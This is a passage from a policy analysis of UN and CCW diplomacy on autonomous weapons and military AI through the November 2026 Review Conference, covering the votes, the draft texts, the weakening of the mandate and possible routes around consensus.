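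The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), lists benefits and risks. States expected AI to improve logistics, intelligence and the precision of attacks, but they also feared that it would leave less time for targeting decisions, weaken human control and cause accidental escalation. Guterres asked nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He also recommended steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, which was close to what he had asked for in 2023.

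The Assembly responded with resolution 80/58, adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to industry, universities and civil society as well as states. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the resolution but abstained on the autonomous weapons text the same day. China also abstained on that text, but it neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it. Some governments may find a resolution on military AI easier to support because nobody is close to proposing a treaty on the subject.

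The exchanges would include the outside participants Guterres wanted, but were meant for sharing views on his report. More than two years after he asked for norms, rules and principles, states had not begun to draft any at the UN.

### The arguments over a treaty

States disagreed about whether existing law was enough and about where to make any new rules. Russia insisted that existing law was enough and that only the expert group should discuss the matter.

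Treaty supporters argue that the law has gaps, or is at least unclear, when a machine selects the target. They say a treaty would settle what the law requires and prevent a patchwork of national rules. Austria, one of these supporters, warned in its reply for the 2024 report that armed groups could acquire these weapons and increase the risks in law enforcement as well as in war.

Opponents of a treaty reply that humanitarian law already covers every weapon. In a paper for the CCW's parties, Russia (2024) maintained that existing law is "fully applicable" and "does not need to be adapted" to autonomous weapons. Treaty supporters also accept that the law applies, but the two sides disagree about what it requires. In the 2025 talks, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgment, whereas the United States regarded them as useful ways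 of complying with the law but not as legal duties. Two armies could therefore both claim to obey the law while leaving very different decisions to machines, which weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Some states prefer a shared interpretation of the law, which might settle the point without a treaty but would require the same agreement on substance as a treaty.

A related objection is that treaty supporters want to add requirements that humanitarian law does not contain. In 2023 the United States and Britain opposed requiring systems to be explainable and traceable, although both had adopted similar principles for their own forces. They also rejected a proposal that operators be able to interrupt a system where feasible, because the law sets no such standard for other weapons. Austria and Mexico answered that the CCW exists to develop humanitarian law further, so a rule's absence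 from current law is no reason to reject it. That answer supports making new rules in general, but each proposed rule still has to be justified. For example, a duty to keep weapons interruptible could rule out the radar-seeking munition described earlier.

Some governments consider it too early to negotiate because states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could make the definition too narrow. Several states replied that negotiators could settle the definition while drafting specific prohibitions. The dispute is only partly technical, because the definition determines which of a country's weapons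 the rules would cover.

Opponents also argue that autonomous weapons may hit targets more precisely, keep soldiers out of danger and avoid mistakes caused by fatigue or anger. The two-tier approach partly addresses this objection because it would permit many such systems under restrictions, but it does not satisfy a government that expects the restrictions themselves to put its forces at a disadvantage.

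Supporters of the CCW as the forum mainly value its technical expertise and the participation of the states with the most advanced weapons. Russia told the First Committee in 2025 that the expert group maintains "a reasonable balance" between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests, and it wanted the group to handle military AI too. Supporters of the General Assembly answer that about a third of UN members are outside the CCW, and that the convention's focus on humanitarian law leaves little room for human rights, policing or the spread of weapons to armed groups.

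Several states also warned that parallel talks would fragment the work. At the New York consultations, Austria (2025) replied that the meetings were "an important bridge" to Geneva and suggested that more states might join the CCW or attend as observers. Diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that treaty supporters were keeping the New York meetings modest to avoid losing a small group of mostly Western governments that accepted only the CCW.

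The consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the talks, but it has become harder to defend. Brazil told the expert group in 2024 that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay. At the CCW's annual meeting that November, Russia used its veto over procedure. It would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

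States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons could have strong terms, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. At the end of 2025 most governments still preferred to wait for the expert group, whose mandate ran until the CCW's review conference in November 2026.

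## The deadline year, 2026

### Military AI from February to June

Governments moved further apart on military AI early in the year. On 4 and 5 February Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, where only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration of non-binding principles. About two thirds or more of the participants had endorsed the documents of the first two summits. The United States and China declined to sign. China had not endorsed the Seoul summit's document either, but the United States had endorsed both earlier texts. Two months before the A Coruña summit, the United States had voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI.

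The UN's first informal exchanges on military AI followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. When the Netherlands proposed them in the First Committee, it said it did "not presume a fixed endpoint" and that states should define one together as their understanding developed, according to a UN transcript. Sixty-three states had co-sponsored the proposal by then. The exchanges had no mandate to draft rules, and three years after Guterres asked for norms on military AI, states still had no body to write them.

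### The expert group's text

There was at least a draft on autonomous weapons. In August, shortly before the expert group's last session under its 2023 mandate, Guterres and the ICRC again appealed for binding rules. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the ICRC also asked states before the November conference to draft such rules within a year, and Guterres backed the call. That timetable ran into 2027, so he had in effect accepted that states would miss his deadline.

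The draft was the rolling text, which the group's Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. The May 2025 version has two tiers, like the 2023 brief, but divides them differently. It would ban autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot be used in accordance with humanitarian law. For all other lethal systems, armed forces would have to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the kinds of target and the area and length of an operation. They would also have to test the weapons and train their users.

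The 2025 draft keeps only one of the two conditions in Guterres's ban, the inability to comply with the law, and makes human control a duty in the regulated tier. This removes the ambiguity of the word "and", but the draft bans only weapons that armies already may not use. If the manufacturer of the drone that attacks people by sensor profile can point to one lawful use, an army could own the drone and would only have to keep enough control over each attack. The draft's second tier is also narrower than the brief's, because the expert group's mandate covers only lethal systems, and Guterres wanted to regulate non-lethal ones too.

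According to a UN transcript, the chair later told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report was weaker than many states wanted. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down" and blames those two governments. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates for international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is milder, finding that the report understates the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

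The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* describes the result as an agreed definition of these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But states did not all agree to the same thing. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that it would join the consensus only on a "clear understanding" about the set of elements. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis of the text, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

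Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft had grown. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement on behalf of 42 states. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to do so, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW, just over half (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the 2025 statement committed its signatories only to negotiating "an instrument", so the count includes states that might have settled for less than a treaty.

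### The push for a negotiating mandate

The Review Conference, which the CCW's parties hold about every five years, had to decide what would follow the expert group's mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the first proposal. Under their plan, a group open to all parties would negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven wanted the negotiators to start from the elements agreed in September, and did not list any prohibitions.

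On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a "draft protocol" due in the second year. Stop Killer Robots continued to call for a one-year timetable. It warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

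On 29 October, less than three weeks before the conference, the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument covering autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The 2025 text, which mentioned only "future negotiations", received 156 votes in the committee, seven fewer than the firmer 2026 request. But the resolution, like the statement of the 42, asked for "an instrument" without specifying its legal force, so a government could vote for it in New York and still oppose a protocol in Geneva.

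### The dispute over the agenda

Russia first contested observers' speaking rights. On 12 and 13 November, the parties to two existing CCW protocols, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, held their annual conferences but could not adopt their agendas. Russia would agree to the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also required the whole slot to end if any party complained of a breach.

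The rule would have applied to every observer, including civil society groups, but Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that Russia's target was the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Britain and the United States also objected, even though the United States, like Russia, opposed binding rules.

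The Review Conference opened on 16 November with the same dispute, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Russia blocked the agenda. The other parties got around this by holding informal closed meetings that excluded observers, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Russia therefore gained much of what it wanted on procedure before the talks on weapons had begun. Guterres urged the delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

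### Five days of bargaining

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Under the consensus rule, this majority could not adopt anything by itself.

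The opponents' positions differed. Russia objected to any negotiations, and delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept them. The United States proposed five more years of talks, leading only to voluntary guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Israel had voted against the October resolution, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye resisted binding rules in Geneva.

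Some supporters of regulation also stopped short of backing a treaty. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Their positions made it harder to present the dispute as one between Russia and everyone else.

The mandate became weaker at nearly every stage, as Løvold's account of the closed meetings shows:

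| When | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | All operative parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | An "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
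| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The term "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework to which parties add protocols. The 2:00 text had already dropped the commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the text contained neither. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, a day late.

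Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The fear was reasonable because the expert group's mandate was ending, and without a decision the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons.

### "Elaborate" and "negotiate"

Under the decision, government experts will develop an instrument based on international humanitarian law and present their results in 2028. According to Stanciuc, the text nowhere calls for the instrument to be legally binding.

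The choice of "elaborate" over "negotiate" matters less than the argument over it suggests, because UN bodies have used "elaborate" for treaty-making before. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's group has been told to produce "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Russia's success in removing "negotiate" matters mainly as a sign of how it will read the mandate. In 2027 its delegates can say that states considered negotiations and rejected them.

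Schialer's mandate would have settled the legal form at the start, leaving states to negotiate only the content. Now they have to agree on both, and the existing mandate does not require them to include any prohibitions. Russia or the United States can block a binding text in the group, and again when the parties decide what to do with its report.

That danger would have remained even with a mandate for a protocol, since the parties would still have needed consensus to adopt it in 2028. But the mandate would have made a refusal more conspicuous, because a state would have had to reject a finished treaty it had agreed to negotiate.

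The decision goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only "a set of elements" (UN, 2025). The group now has to write the instrument itself by a set date.

### A first step or a failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still produce results. Their work depends on the process continuing, but the comparison with the old mandate gives some support to their view.

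Campaigners and the ICRC saw the decision as a failure. The ICRC regretted it and repeated its appeal for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement". Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

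Part of the critics' case is that the weapons may spread during the two years. Anna Hehir, also of the Future of Life Institute, expects this because individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or build some of them, unlike nuclear weapons. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few places but not yet widely. If that is right, states are giving up a period when rules would be easier to accept, since few armies yet depend on the weapons the rules would restrict.

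The result is a failure by the standard of the 2023 brief, which asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. ABC News gives Guterres's deadline as the date for launching negotiations, but states did not do that either. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so his successor will have to decide whether to set a new date. The decision has some value as a step towards rules, but only if Russia and the United States change their positions by 2028 or other states use the group's work elsewhere.

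### Routes around consensus

The convention itself offers one route. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol on a new category of weapons, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. A majority of the 128 parties is 65. The 66 that were ready to negotiate on the draft text would be just enough, but being ready to negotiate in the expert group does not commit them to overriding Russia.

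Under Article 8, no state can veto the holding of a conference, but one might still be able to veto its result. States adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely argue that a protocol needs consensus as well. Supporters could reply that the practice has become stricter than originally intended. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". The conference would have to settle this when it adopted its rules of procedure, and the dispute could take up much of its time.

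The General Assembly is the simpler route legally, because it can open treaty talks by a vote and let the negotiators make decisions by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. It can also adopt a text that was blocked under consensus rules. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. States could do the same in 2028 with a text from the CCW's group, provided they had not already weakened it to keep Russia and the United States on board.

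In the October vote, 163 states asked the CCW to negotiate. Some may have done so because they wanted the matter to stay there, so the vote does not show that a majority would support moving the talks elsewhere. A separate resolution in the autumn of 2027 would show how many have changed their minds since Geneva.

Some campaigners would rather negotiate a treaty outside the UN. Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Willing governments could start one without anyone's permission. Its supporters would have to hope that the resulting treaty also influenced states that refused to join, by making the weapons harder to justify.
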